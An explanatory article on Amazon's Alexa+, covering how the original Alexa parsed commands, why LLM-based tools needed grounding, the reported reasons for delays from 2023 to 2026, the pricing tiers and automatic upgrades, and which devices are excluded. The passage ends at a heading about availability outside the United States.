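# Alexa+ and its release to all US users in February 2026

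## What is Alexa+, and how does it differ from the original Alexa?

Alexa+ is a version of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa rebuilt on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Amazon opened it to everyone in the United States on February 4, 2026, nearly a year after a limited preview began, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026). Amazon Prime subscribers get it at no extra cost, and others pay $19.99 a month for the full version.

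Amazon announced Alexa in November 2014 together with the Echo, a loudspeaker with microphones that answered spoken requests. People used it to play music, set timers, hear the weather and, with compatible bulbs and plugs, switch things on and off around the house. Amazon (2026) describes Alexa+ as having "an entirely new architecture", which is fair for the part that works out what the person wants, where the big change is. The description is less fair for the rest of the system, since a microphone still picks up the request and devices such as lamps still receive instructions.

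### How the original Alexa handled a command

Suppose someone in 2019 says "Alexa, turn on the kitchen light" to an Echo. The Echo is listening only for its wake word, which is "Alexa" unless the owner has picked another. A small model on the device detects the word, according to Amazon's *How our scientists are making Alexa smarter*. The Echo starts sending audio to Amazon's data centres only when this model detects the wake word. Speech recognition software there turns the audio into text and judges when the person has stopped talking.

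Once the system has the text "turn on the kitchen light", it has to interpret it. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the Alexa team, describes how the original Alexa did this by identifying an *intent*, which is the action the user wants, and filling in *slots*, which hold the details the action needs. Here the intent is to switch something on, and the one slot holds "kitchen light". Kumar and colleagues compare this to a call to an API, a defined interface through which one program uses another's functions. The intent corresponds to the function, and the slots correspond to the values it needs.

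For skills, the voice apps that outside developers built for Alexa, the team combined two methods of putting a sentence into the right form. Each developer wrote sample phrases, which software compiled into a recogniser that was certain to accept every phrase on the list. Statistical models, trained on the samples and on data from Amazon, predicted the right form for other phrases. Amazon's data was needed because developers who had not yet launched a skill had no real requests to train the models on, only phrases they had made up.

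So developers had to think up many sample phrases. Francis (2020), in *Tips for Building an Alexa Skill with SLU in Mind* (SLU is spoken language understanding), advised them to list "what is", "what's" and "tell me" as separate openings for the same horoscope request, and to provide too many samples rather than too few. Amazon itself wrote the phrases for lamps and other household devices. In its *Tutorial* for a pretend light bulb, the supported commands are "Alexa, turn on the light" and "Alexa, turn off the light".

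Once the form was filled in, Amazon's own software handled requests for timers, weather and the like. A lamp usually belongs to another company's system, so a lamp request went to that company's skill, which Amazon's documentation now calls an add-on. When the owner linked the lamp to Alexa, the skill had sent Amazon a description of the lamp and the functions it supported, and the owner had given it a name. In an example from Amazon's developer documentation, Alexa sends the skill a message, called a directive, which contains the function to run, an identifier for the device that the customer named "kitchen light", and proof of whose account it is. *Alexa.PowerController* defines TurnOn, the function that switches a lamp on. The skill checks the proof and contacts the lamp maker's servers, and the lamp comes on. Amazon then receives a message reporting whether the request worked.

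Finally, text-to-speech software turns a short reply such as "OK" into audio, and the Echo plays it. All of this had to happen within a second or two, because people do not wait longer than that for a voice to answer. Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa's AI, gave that figure in a talk at the December 2025 conference of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. *AWS re:Invent 2025* contains Kazuya's transcript of the talk.

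### Why an unusual phrasing failed

The form's weakness was that a request had to match or closely resemble one that somebody had foreseen. Otherwise, the intent or a slot was left empty, and the user heard something like "Sorry, I didn't understand that." Francis's advice for avoiding this was that "the phrase should be predictable", which makes the user responsible for preventing the error.

In Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025), Daniel Wroclawski writes that the old assistant needed the words "turn on the kitchen sink light", while Alexa+ also accepts "turn on the light over the sink". The two requests mean the same thing to a person, but they differ for a system of intents and slots. The second probably fails at the slot, because "turn on" still identifies the action but no device in the account is named "light over the sink". "It's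 dark in here" is even harder for such a system because it contains neither an action nor a device. The old Alexa also took only one command at a time. To turn on the lights, set the thermostat and open the blinds, Wroclawski had to give three commands and say "Alexa" before each one.

The original Alexa could understand requests worded in different ways. Amazon's *Key Terms to Know Before You Start Building Alexa Skills* gives the example of "Alexa, what's it like outside?", which the system could take as a request for the local forecast even though it doesn't contain the word "weather". Alexa's statistical models handled varied wording best for popular requests, where Amazon had plenty of examples, and much less well for something like one family's name for a lamp.

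Amazon also found a way to learn from the failures. Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, collected some typical ones:

| What the user said, as Alexa transcribed it | What went wrong | Wording that would have worked |
|---|---|---|
| "play maj and dragons" | Speech recognition misheard the name of a band | "play imagine dragons" |
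| "don't play this song again skip" | The words were right, but the system could not interpret them | "thumbs down this song" |
| "play bazzi angel" | The user had the song's title wrong | "play beautiful by bazzi" |

The team reasoned that users whose requests fail often try again in other words, and that some of them find wording that works. It took three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and split them into sessions, with no more than 45 seconds between consecutive requests. It marked a session as a failure if it ended with the user cutting Alexa off ("stop") or giving up after an apology, and otherwise as a success. The team used the counts to estimate how likely users were to move from any given request to each possible rewording, and how likely each rewording was to succeed. It multiplied the two probabilities to score each rewording. If a rewording scored higher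 than the original request did by itself, the system would silently substitute it the next time anyone used the original wording.

In a live comparison on real customers, this cut the failure rate of the requests it rewrote by more than 30 percent and improved 11.8 requests for every one it made worse. That is a good result for a patch, but Ponnusamy and colleagues only trusted a rewording after enough different customers had gone through it. The method was therefore better suited to common errors, such as mispronouncing a band's name, than to requests few people make, such as one about the light over a particular sink.

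Skills made the original Alexa more awkward to use. To open one, the user normally had to know its name and say it, as in "Alexa, ask Horoscope Reader my horoscope for Leo today." While a skill was open, none of Alexa's own functions were available. Kumar and colleagues designed it this way so that a badly made skill could not interfere with the rest of Alexa, but they conceded that it made talking to the assistant less natural.

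### A very large thing to replace

In 2014, Alexa had about 13 skills, all made by Amazon, and was available only to customers in the United States, according to Rupanagudi. Kumar and colleagues counted more than 25,000 skills by November 2017. AWS's *Next-Generation Personal Assistant* reports over 600 million Alexa devices worldwide by late 2025. Speakers at the AWS conference sometimes described this as 600 million customers, but it is safer to read it as a count of devices, since many homes have more than one Echo.

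Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa and Echo, said in January 2026 that 97 percent of the Alexa devices the company had ever shipped could run Alexa+, as Stuff reported. This is convenient for owners, but it also meant that Amazon was mostly changing devices that were already part of people's daily routines, rather than selling new ones to people who wanted them.

Many owners had set up routines, which are sequences of actions triggered by a spoken phrase, a set time or an event in the house. Others used Alexa to check on a grandparent through a device in the grandparent's home. Rupanagudi said both had to keep working, and that switching on lights by voice has been invaluable to customers with disabilities, for whom a failure is more than a nuisance. Outside developers also needed continuity, because their code expected requests in the old format.

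The original Alexa was rigid, but a phrase on its list produced the same action every time. With a language model, that consistency isn't guaranteed. Luu Tran, an engineer who worked on Alexa+, told the same audience that playing the right music on the right speaker "most of the time" was not good enough, and that errors compound in a system with many steps. For example, if a request depended on four decisions by a model, each right 99% of the time, about one request in 25 would fail, which is too often for something like a light switch.

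### What a language model can do, and why it cannot switch on a lamp

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are often parts of words. To answer a request, it produces the next token based on the tokens so far, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Running a trained model this way is called inference, as distinct from training.

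A model trained on text handles varied phrasing well because people have written about lights, sinks and dark rooms in many different ways, so no one has to list the variants for it. When Wroclawski told Alexa+ that it was "really damp in the bathroom", the exhaust fan came on. His five-year-old's pauses and repeated words regularly caused the old Alexa to fail, but Alexa+ handles the child's requests almost every time.

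An LLM produces only text. If asked to turn on the kitchen light, a model on its own may well reply "Done, the light is on" while the light stays off, because nothing connects its output to the light. Engineers add that connection by giving the model tools, though AWS's *Use a tool to complete an Amazon Bedrock model response* explains that even then "the model doesn't directly call the tool." Instead, the software sends the model the user's request along with a description of the available functions. If the model responds with a request for one of them, with the values filled in, ordinary code runs the function and sends back the result, which the model uses to write a reply. Software that uses a model in this way to carry out tasks, often over several steps, is called an agent.

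A function and its values correspond to an intent and its slots in the original Alexa. The resemblance is partly deliberate, since Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they had kept the format simple so that Amazon could later change the model behind it without disrupting developers. In Alexa+, the LLM takes over interpreting the request and choosing among what Amazon calls experts, which are bundles of functions for one kind of task. Nothing changes for a device such as a lamp, and Amazon's page on smart home devices still described the same exchange of directives in April 2026, two months after the release.

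A second gap, which fluency tends to hide, is that an LLM's training covers lamps in general but not the ones in a given house. Rupanagudi gave the example of a user who remarks that it looks dark in here. The model correctly inferred that it should look for a light, but then tried to turn on one that did not exist in that home. Engineers call this a hallucination. The remedy is grounding, which means supplying the model with facts it can rely on, such as the list of devices in the account. Alexa+ can also miss a device that does exist. It failed for weeks to recognise Wroclawski's motorised kitchen curtain, which was registered in the Alexa app, and then one day did. Apple's older assistant Siri, which he calls "much dumber", had worked the same curtain all along.

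Alexa+ uses several AI models, including models from Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude families. Amazon first released Nova in December 2024, and it is a major investor in Anthropic, an AI company. The Alexa teams get both Nova and Claude through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that gives software access to models from several companies. According to AWS, Alexa+ sends each request to the model or other AI service that suits it best.

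Amazon had decided what the new Alexa was for well before customers could rely on it. When Amazon (2023) presented an LLM for Alexa, its examples were "Alexa, I'm cold", which would turn up the heating, and a single sentence that would close the blinds, turn off the lights and start the vacuum cleaner.

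## Why did it take from 2023 to 2026 to release the new Alexa?

Amazon gave that presentation on September 20, 2023, in Arlington, Virginia. David Limp, who then ran the devices division, said "Alexa, let's chat" and talked with the assistant about college football. Several times he turned away to address the audience, then resumed the conversation without repeating the wake word. In its live blog of the event, Amazon (2023) called the exchange "conversational and fast". Tech.co's *Thanks to AI, Amazon Alexa Is More Human Than Ever* reported that Alexa was slow to respond. This kind of delay, called latency, was still holding up the release more than a year later.

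The new Alexa ran on a large language model that Amazon said it had custom-built for voice. The company promised US customers a free preview "soon" on every Echo, including the original from 2014. In an interview that day, reproduced in Rev's *Amazon Rolls Out Generative A.I. Alexa Transcript* (2023), Limp said anyone with an Echo would get the preview by the end of the year.

Amazon tried the "Let's chat" feature on small groups of customers but never opened it to the public. The company had internally aimed to have a test version by early 2024, according to *Amazon unveils its long-awaited AI version of the Alexa voice assistant* (Day and Gurman, 2025). In January 2024, Business Insider reported that technical trouble and internal politics were delaying the project and that testers complained of inaccurate answers (cited in ChannelNews' *New AI Version Of Alexa Delayed*). By then Limp had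 retired, and Panos Panay, who had run Microsoft's Surface hardware business, had taken over.

### What former employees said went wrong

The most detailed account of these months is *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* (Goldman, 2024), published by Fortune on June 12, 2024. Sharon Goldman interviewed more than a dozen former employees who had worked on AI for Alexa. They spoke anonymously because they had signed non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. One said that the version shown on stage in September had failed Amazon's "go/no-go" criteria for release.

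Several of them blamed a shortage of data. Alexa's customers had spent years talking to it in short commands, so Amazon had very little real conversation to train a model on and had to generate artificial dialogues. A research scientist who had worked on the model said it was trained on 3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3. For fine-tuning, a later stage of training that adapts a model to particular tasks, the scientist counted about 1 million examples, half of them good, compared with Meta's 10 million. The scientist also complained about the data's quality, and blamed Amazon's insistence on using its own slow annotation staff.

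Two sources said the team also didn't have enough of the newest Nvidia chips and worked mostly with the previous generation. Others said that Alexa came second to Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which makes much of the company's profit, while the Alexa division reportedly lost billions of dollars a year. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Amazon focused mainly on Bedrock, the AWS service that now supplies models to Alexa+.

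Internal politics also caused a technical problem. Alexa's staff worked in large divisions, called domains, for Home, Music, Shopping and so on. Each had its own vice president and accuracy targets, and each wanted to fine-tune the one shared model. If the Home team trained the model to handle thermostats and the Music team then trained it on playlists, it got worse at thermostats. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A scientist from the Home team said that finding a setting that suited 12 domains was "almost a lottery", and that months went by with little progress. This is the most convincing part of the article, because it explains how the way staff were organised could damage the model, and because catastrophic forgetting is well known in machine learning.

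A former manager concluded that Amazon would have to run the old and new software side by side for a while, since customers still expected timers and lights to work. But according to the manager, whom Amazon laid off in November 2023, management's message at that time was still to "burn the bridge" with the old Alexa.

Amazon rejected much of this. A spokesperson called the information "dated" and said the company had hundreds of thousands of graphics processors and other AI chips. She denied that Alexa had low priority and that privacy concerns had kept the team from using Claude, though she gave no evidence of how the new Alexa used the model.

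It is fair to object that former employees' accounts may be dated, but many of these sources had left within the previous six months. The chip figure covers the whole company, but the complaint was about how many chips reached the Alexa team. However, most of the numbers in the article come from a single scientist, and nobody outside Amazon could check them.

Goldman's article quotes one critic by name, Mihail Eric, a former Alexa scientist who had posted publicly that the organisation was "riddled with technical and bureaucratic problems." Eric left in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so his post is good evidence only of trouble at Alexa before the new project began.

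### The dates Amazon missed in 2024

On August 30, 2024, Reuters reported that Claude would be the main model behind the new Alexa. *Amazon turns to Anthropic’s Claude for Alexa AI revamp* (Bensinger, 2024) cited five unnamed people with direct knowledge of the plans. One said early versions using Amazon's own software sometimes took six or seven seconds to acknowledge a request and reply. The sources said Amazon had turned to Claude because it performed better.

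Less than three months earlier, former employees had told Fortune that the team could not use Claude at all. Amazon may have changed its mind over the summer, or the former employees may have been wrong, as the company insisted. Amazon told Reuters that it starts with its own models and also uses partners' models. In February 2025, it confirmed that Claude was one of the models in Alexa+, but it has not confirmed that Alexa+ "primarily" uses Claude.

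The same five people expected a release in October 2024. Amazon planned to charge $5 to $10 a month for the new version, known internally as "Remarkable", and to keep the "Classic" Alexa free. The Alexa division was unprofitable, and senior managers had called 2024 a critical year for showing that it could bring in real sales. An analyst at Bank of America estimated that 10 percent of roughly 100 million active users might pay, which comes to $600 million a year at $5 a month. Some employees doubted that people would pay for something they were used to getting free.

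October passed without a release. Bloomberg reported that Amazon had delayed the release to 2025 and cut off access to the test version. The new Alexa was also more likely than the old one to fail at simple jobs such as setting a timer, according to Engadget's summary, *Amazon reportedly bumped back its AI-powered Alexa to next year* (2024). On October 31, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the next generation of assistants would be better at "taking actions" as well as answering questions. Del Rey's *Amazon’s CEO dropped a big hint* (2024) noted that Jassy gave no release date.

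Better evidence came out on November 18, 2024, when Fortune published *Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot* (Del Rey, 2024), which describes more than a dozen pages of internal documents written between August and early November. The documents mention at least three target dates in 2024 for announcing the new Alexa, the last of which was November 14. A November memo called latency "a critical issue requiring significant improvements" before a launch. Testers had given the assistant a satisfaction score of 4.57 out of 7, below Amazon's target of 5.5.

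According to one of the documents, an August memo, the new Alexa would launch with just over 300 skills, compared with about 100,000 on the original, and customers would resent paying a subscription for less. Nearly 10 percent of active Echo users, 3.8 million people, had devices that could not run the new version. An Amazon spokesperson said that some of the plans did not match what the company would eventually release, but declined to say which.

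In January 2025, Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's work on artificial general intelligence and had been Alexa's chief architect, told the Financial Times that hallucinations, latency and reliability all still needed work. "Hallucinations have to be close to zero," he said in the interview, which also ran in The Irish Times as *Amazon races to transplant Alexa’s ‘brain’ with generative AI* (2025). He added that the whole industry had yet to solve the problem. Several former staff members told the Financial Times that the main cause of the delay was the difficulty of joining the old, predictable software to the new, unpredictable models. Amazon similarly said the job was "not as simple as overlaying" a language model on the existing service.

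On February 14, 2025, the Washington Post reported another delay. The public release would come no earlier than March 31, partly because the assistant was getting test questions wrong. The Post cited an internal memo and an unnamed employee, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Reportedly Delaying Updated Alexa Over Incorrect Answers*. The unveiling still went ahead as planned.

### The unveiling on February 26, 2025

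Jassy opened the event in New York where Panay presented Alexa+. A video showed the assistant booking concert tickets and a restaurant table and texting a babysitter, and Panay held what he said was a live conversation with it. Amazon promised that Alexa+ could order groceries and takeout, answer questions about documents, and work in a web browser and a new phone app as well as on Echo devices. In the most ambitious example, it would find a repair service for a broken oven through the website Thumbtack, book the visit and report back without supervision. Alexa+ would cost $19.99 a month, at least double what Reuters had reported, but Prime members would pay nothing extra.

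Panay explained the wait by saying that "until this moment – right this moment — we have been limited by the technology". This is hard to reconcile with September 2023, when Amazon presented much the same idea as nearly ready.

In 2023 Amazon described a single custom-built model, but the 2025 version used a mix of Nova and Claude models. Goldman (2025), in *Amazon’s new AI-powered Alexa is finally here*, called this an apparent shift in strategy. According to Tech Brew's *Amazon unveils Alexa’s long-awaited AI boost*, Rausch, the Alexa vice president, called the new version "a complete re-architecture" and said it was much more than "taking an LLM and jacking it into the original Alexa". Jassy said the team had been working on it "for several months", although 17 months had passed since Limp's demonstration. Jassy may have been speaking loosely, but together the remarks suggest that Amazon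 dropped much of its first attempt and started again, which would account for a good part of the delay.

### Early access, March 2025 to February 2026

Early access began on March 31, 2025. Amazon admitted what it called a "small number" of customers, starting with owners of the Echo Show 8, 10, 15 and 21, which have screens, according to Android Authority's *Alexa Plus makes an Apple Intelligence-esque debut with numerous missing features* (2025). Others joined a waitlist and received invitations in waves. The service was free for everyone for the time being.

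Jassy gave the first count on May 1, 2025, saying Amazon had rolled Alexa+ out to more than 100,000 users, PYMNTS reported in *Amazon’s Alexa+ Voice Assistant Draws 100,000 Users as Rollout Continues*. The figure covers everyone with access, whether or not they used it. Two weeks later, Reuters' *Weeks after Amazon's Alexa+ AI launch, a mystery* (2025) found scant evidence that ordinary customers had the product. Amazon replied that it was "simply wrong" to say Alexa+ wasn't available and that "hundreds of thousands" had access, according to The Verge's *Amazon claims its ‘constantly inviting’ new customers to Alexa Plus*. Both accounts could be true, since a few hundred thousand people are easy to miss among the owners of 600 million devices.

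In June 2025 the number of people with access passed one million, according to The Verge's *More than a million people now have Alexa Plus* (2025). Nobody on The Verge's staff had it yet, but users had begun posting about it on Reddit and Facebook. All of these figures count people who were given access, whether or not they used it.

Amazon's wording became vaguer as the numbers grew. In early January 2026, when it opened Alexa.com to everyone in early access, Amazon wrote that Alexa+ had "scaled to tens of millions of customers", which could mean people who had been given access, had signed up or were using it. Later that month, Amazon began upgrading Prime members automatically.

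On February 4, 2026, the day early access ended, Amazon (2026) announced that "tens of millions joined our Early Access program", which is a count of enrolment. *Alexa+, Amazon's AI assistant, is now available to everyone in the U.S* (Perez, 2026) reported that Amazon also told TechCrunch that day that tens of millions of customers were "using Alexa+ now". Without a period such as a day or a month, the second figure doesn't show how many people were regular users.

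### Features that came late

On March 31, 2025, Alexa+ lacked much of what Amazon had shown in New York. According to internal documents obtained by The Washington Post, several features did not yet meet Amazon's standards for release. Some would take two months and others longer, according to the passage Siegler quotes. The first column of the table comes from Android Authority's summary of the Post's report. The second draws on Amazon's announcements of January and February 2026 and on its February 2025 announcement, which it updated on July 21, 2026 (Amazon, 2025).

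| Missing when early access began | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Chatting with Alexa+ in a web browser | Open to everyone in early access from early January 2026 |
| Building shopping lists and ordering from stores | By January 2026, Alexa+ could fill an Amazon Fresh or Whole Foods cart, ready to order |
| Ordering takeout on Grubhub through a conversation | Takeout is among the working features in the February 2026 announcement; the July 2026 update names Grubhub |
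| Thinking up gift ideas and ordering them on Amazon | The July 2026 update describes product research and purchases in general |
| Making up a story to entertain children | Not in the July 2026 update |
| Recognising family members by camera and reminding them of chores | Not in the July 2026 update |

Each feature arrived no later than the date given, and some may have arrived months earlier. A feature's absence from a promotional page is weak evidence that Amazon never released it.

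The most awkward gap was that users could upload documents for Alexa+ to summarise but could not delete them without help from Amazon's staff. Amazon expected to fix this within a few weeks.

The oven repair is harder to date. In the February 2026 announcement, Amazon said that customers can schedule home repairs. Five months later, the updated page still said that Alexa+ "will be able to" navigate the web and arrange a repair unsupervised. Alexa+ could probably book a repair through a direct connection with a partner company before it could do so by operating websites, though Amazon's pages don't say this explicitly.

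### Which explanations have evidence behind them

Technical problems are the best-documented reason for the delay up to February 2025. Prasad explicitly acknowledged them, and Amazon's internal November 2024 memo and test score also support this explanation. Amazon missed its customer satisfaction target by almost a full point and held the product back. This also fits Day and Gurman's report that people inside Amazon thought they might get only one good chance to win customers back, although the report names no source for this.

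The organisational explanations come almost entirely from anonymous sources, though that doesn't make them false. Business Insider reported internal politics five months before Fortune did, and the Financial Times heard similar complaints seven months after Fortune, but the three may have talked to some of the same people. The conflict between domains is the most credible explanation, because former employees described how it caused harm. The chip shortage is less credible because the claim came from two anonymous sources and was denied, although the denial didn't fully answer them. It is impossible to tell whether Alexa lost out to AWS without knowing how Amazon divided its staff and computing power.

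The former employees blamed overconfidence for Amazon's promise of a preview by the end of 2023, which technical trouble also can't explain. One had heard that senior executives experimented with ChatGPT early on and came away with an unrealistic idea of how quickly they could build something similar. This account is second-hand, but something like it must be true unless Limp announced a date he knew Amazon would miss.

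The ten months of early access are the least explained part of the history. Amazon denied going slowly on purpose. TechRadar's *The curious case of the missing Alexa+ users* quotes the company as saying "we scale as we learn". Reuters suggested that speed, accuracy and the cost of running the models might have slowed the rollout. The documents the Post saw show why particular features were late, but not why it took until June to admit the first million people.

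## Who can use Alexa+, and what does it cost them?

On February 4, 2026, Amazon ended early access to Alexa+ and divided US access into three tiers. People without Prime could no longer use the full assistant for free.

| Tier | Price | Where it works | Household | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ for Prime | Nothing beyond the Prime fee | Echo and other Alexa devices, Alexa.com, the Alexa app | Covers everyone | None |
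| Alexa+ chat | Free | Text chat at Alexa.com and in the Alexa app | Amazon mentions no household cover | Amazon restricts heavy use |
| Alexa+ subscription (without Prime) | $19.99 a month | Echo and other Alexa devices, Alexa.com, the Alexa app | Covers everyone | None |

The table uses the tier names from Amazon's announcement as revised on September 1, 2026. Amazon said the new version describes the tiers better. In February the paid tier was called "Alexa+: Unlimited", according to Chain Store Age, a retail trade magazine. That name could have led Prime members to think they needed to buy it. For people without Prime, the price, the limits and the places where Alexa+ works are the same in both versions.

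The free chat is a chatbot much like ChatGPT. On the sign-in page for the browser version, *Alexa+ at your fingertips*, Amazon suggests using it to draft messages, create images and plan events. Prime members and subscribers can start a conversation on a computer and continue it on an Echo, but free users can't, because Amazon offers no free Alexa+ on Echo devices. The marketing news site PPC Land pointed out on the day of the release that Amazon had not said how much use the free tier allows.

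Alexa+ does not let people switch between Amazon accounts on a device, so Amazon recommends one of two arrangements on its help page for families. In the first, every adult upgrades from their own account and joins an Amazon Family, which lets adults at the same address share benefits. They must also agree to share payment methods before Prime's benefits, including Alexa+, extend to the others. In the second, the household registers every device to one account. A couple with speakers on two accounts would then have to reset one person's speakers to factory settings and set them up again.

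### Why the subscription costs more than Prime

Alexa+ alone costs $19.99 a month. Prime, which includes Alexa+, costs most members $14.99 a month or $139 a year. AppleInsider called it "odd" that Alexa+ alone costs more. The difference is $5 for someone who pays monthly, and a year of Alexa+ alone costs $239.88, which is $100.88 more than annual Prime. People who buy only Alexa+ get the same version as Prime members, but no free delivery, films or music.

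These prices still held in the autumn. Amazon kept the $19.99 figure when it revised its announcement in September, and Money Talks News' *Prime Still Costs $139. But Here Are 6 Perks Amazon Took Away* (2026) reported on October 1 that Amazon had not raised the price of Prime in more than four years. AppleInsider's monthly figure dates from February, but it probably still holds if the annual price hasn't changed.

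Amazon's announcement doesn't explain why Alexa+ costs more on its own than Prime does. It says that Prime "provides the best value" because it bundles so much into one membership, and that Alexa+ helps members get more out of benefits such as Prime Video and Amazon Music. PPC Land inferred that Alexa+ is meant to make Prime more attractive, not to earn money by itself. The pricing supports this inference, because a company that wanted to sell many standalone subscriptions would be unlikely to charge more for them than for a bundle that includes the same product.

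Another possible explanation is that Amazon simply charged the going rate. Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ now available for everyone* noted that $19.99 a month is in line with the price of other AI assistants, such as Google's Gemini, and the cost of running the models gives Amazon a reason not to go much lower. Both explanations could be true, because a price people know from rival products also makes free access look like a benefit worth $240 a year to Prime members. The $5 to $10 a month that Amazon considered in 2024 would have made the subscription a real alternative to Prime, but at $19.99 it mainly suits people who want Alexa+ and are determined not to join Prime.

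### How Amazon moved existing users over

Prime members who wanted Alexa+ could say "Alexa, upgrade to Alexa+" to an Echo or log in at Alexa.com. Amazon upgraded many others automatically. On December 30, 2025, the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025) reported complaints on Reddit and Facebook about upgrades that people had not requested. Android Authority's *Amazon users now have three ways to access Alexa Plus* dates the automatic upgrades to mid-January, which is probably when they became widespread.

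Before the upgrade, Amazon told Prime members that they were getting Alexa+ for free and that the upgrade "won't require any action from you" (Vice, 2026). A confirmation email would follow, after which they could switch back by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+." They could not refuse the upgrade beforehand, according to Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026). Having to accept it and then undo it annoyed many who preferred the original Alexa.

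The message presented Alexa+ as a benefit of Prime some weeks before the official release. Two days after Android Authority's report, Vice clarified that early access was still free for everyone. The upgrades make Amazon's user numbers harder to interpret, since the tens of millions it reported in February may have included many people who had never chosen Alexa+.

The research firm EMARKETER forecast in *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust* that 22.7 percent of the US population would use Alexa in 2026, and it expected the upgrade to Alexa+ to reach most of them.

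According to Amazon's *Activate and Set Up Alexa+*, people get Alexa+ automatically if they join Prime through Alexa or buy the Alexa+ subscription, which Amazon's help pages call the "Alexa+ Standard plan". Those who join Prime elsewhere, for example while shopping, have to activate Alexa+ separately on Amazon's website, so some people are probably paying for a membership that includes it while their Echo still runs the original Alexa.

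### Going back to the original Alexa

Users can return to the original Alexa with the current command, "End Alexa+", according to Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription*. Prime members can also deactivate Alexa+ on the web, which ends it immediately. Paying subscribers who cancel keep Alexa+ until the end of the billing period. One member of a household can leave without ending the main account holder's subscription.

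Make Tech Easier's *Amazon’s Forcing Alexa Plus On Prime Members*, whose writer switched back to the original Alexa after a week, warned that the spoken command might take several tries and that Alexa+ might first praise the upgrade. It advised users to keep asking. PiunikaWeb said that each device needed its own command, whereas Make Tech Easier described a single change for all the devices on an account. Amazon may have changed the process between the two articles, or users may have had different experiences.

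Going back has some side effects:

- The device returns with Follow-Up Mode switched on, so it keeps listening briefly after each reply in case the user has another request. Saying "turn off Follow-Up Mode" stops this.
- Leaving Alexa+ automatically cancels Photo Gallery Unlimited, a separate subscription for Echo Show devices, according to Amazon's *Manage Your Photo Gallery Unlimited Subscription*.
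- The free chat at Alexa.com and in the Alexa app stays available, because users cannot deactivate it.

Android Authority reported on a Reddit user who said the original Alexa "flooded" them with ads after they switched back from Alexa+, so they returned to Alexa+. One complaint is not enough to show that Amazon treats people who leave Alexa+ differently.

### Which devices and accounts are excluded

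Despite Amazon's promise in 2023, the original Echo did not make the final list. Amazon's *Compatibility of Alexa+ with Alexa Built-in Devices* excludes these models:

| Kind of device | Models that cannot run Alexa+ |
|---|---|
| Echo speakers | Echo (first and second generation), Echo Dot (first generation), Amazon Tap |
| Echo devices with screens | Echo Show (first and second generation), Echo Spot (first generation) |
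| Fire TV | Devices running Fire OS 5, an old version of Amazon's operating system |
| Tablets | Fire 7, and any tablet running Fire OS 5, 6 or 7 |

For owners of second-generation Echos, Amazon's list is a better source than older guides. BGR's *Every Amazon Echo Speaker Compatible With Alexa+*, written during early access, does not list that model as excluded and says that most devices from the second generation onwards will work. It also lists the Echo Hub, Studio, Auto and Buds as not yet supported, but none of these is among Amazon's exclusions now.

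If Rausch's figure of 97 percent is right, the excluded models make up 3 percent of 600 million devices, or 18 million, although some of those are surely no longer in use. The excluded models keep working with the original Alexa, even on an account that has Alexa+, so one home can have both assistants. Amazon therefore has to keep the old software running for as long as it supports these devices, much as the former manager who spoke to Fortune had predicted.

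Under Amazon's *Alexa+ Requirements*, a user needs a compatible device set to a supported language and a personal Amazon account set to a supported country. Alexa+ does not work with business accounts, so a firm that has registered an Echo to one would have to reset the device and register it to somebody's personal account.

Alexa+ also runs on some products that Amazon does not make. PPC Land lists certain Samsung televisions, BMW cars, Bosch coffee machines and Oura health rings.

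### Free on Fire TV from August 2026

On August 19, 2026, Amazon made Alexa+ free on compatible Fire TV devices in the United States, without requiring a Prime membership. Until then, people without Prime had to pay $19.99 a month to talk to Alexa+ on any Amazon device. The offer covers current Fire TV Sticks, the Fire TV Cube, Amazon's Ember televisions and some televisions from other makers, including Hisense and Panasonic. Amazon upgrades these devices automatically and says it may add more later.

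Viewers can ask for "a top-rated thriller" and then for "something newer", ask Alexa+ general questions, dim the lights, or see the picture from a compatible security camera. But Mehta (2026), in *Amazon is giving Fire TV owners Alexa Plus for free*, points out that the free version doesn't extend to the owner's Echo devices. Routines, searches for particular moments in recordings from Ring (Amazon's brand of home cameras), and the advanced settings for automating household devices also still require Prime or the subscription.

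Offering Alexa+ free on Fire TV gave away something that had been a reason to join Prime, which makes it less likely that Amazon uses the assistant mainly to sell memberships. Amazon says the change brings a better voice experience to millions more customers. Free access on the television could still lead some people to Prime, because they would need to pay to use Alexa+ on a kitchen speaker. But that is a guess about Amazon's motives, and making Fire TV more attractive than rival streaming devices would be reason enough for the change.

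Two days later, Amazon raised the prices of Echo and Fire TV devices. Herrera (2026) reported in *Amazon quietly hiked prices on Echo, Fire TV, Kindle, and eero overnight* that the company blamed "significant increases" in the cost of memory. People who already owned a compatible Fire TV got Alexa+ for free, but new buyers had to pay more for the device. Despite the timing, there is little reason to think that Amazon was recovering the cost of free Alexa+, because the increase also covered Kindle e-readers and eero routers, and Apple, Dell and Microsoft had made similar moves.

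Amazon's help page *Activate and Set Up Alexa+* lists Fire TV, Echo devices and Fire tablets as having no free access. For Fire TV, this is out of date in the United States.

### Outside the United States

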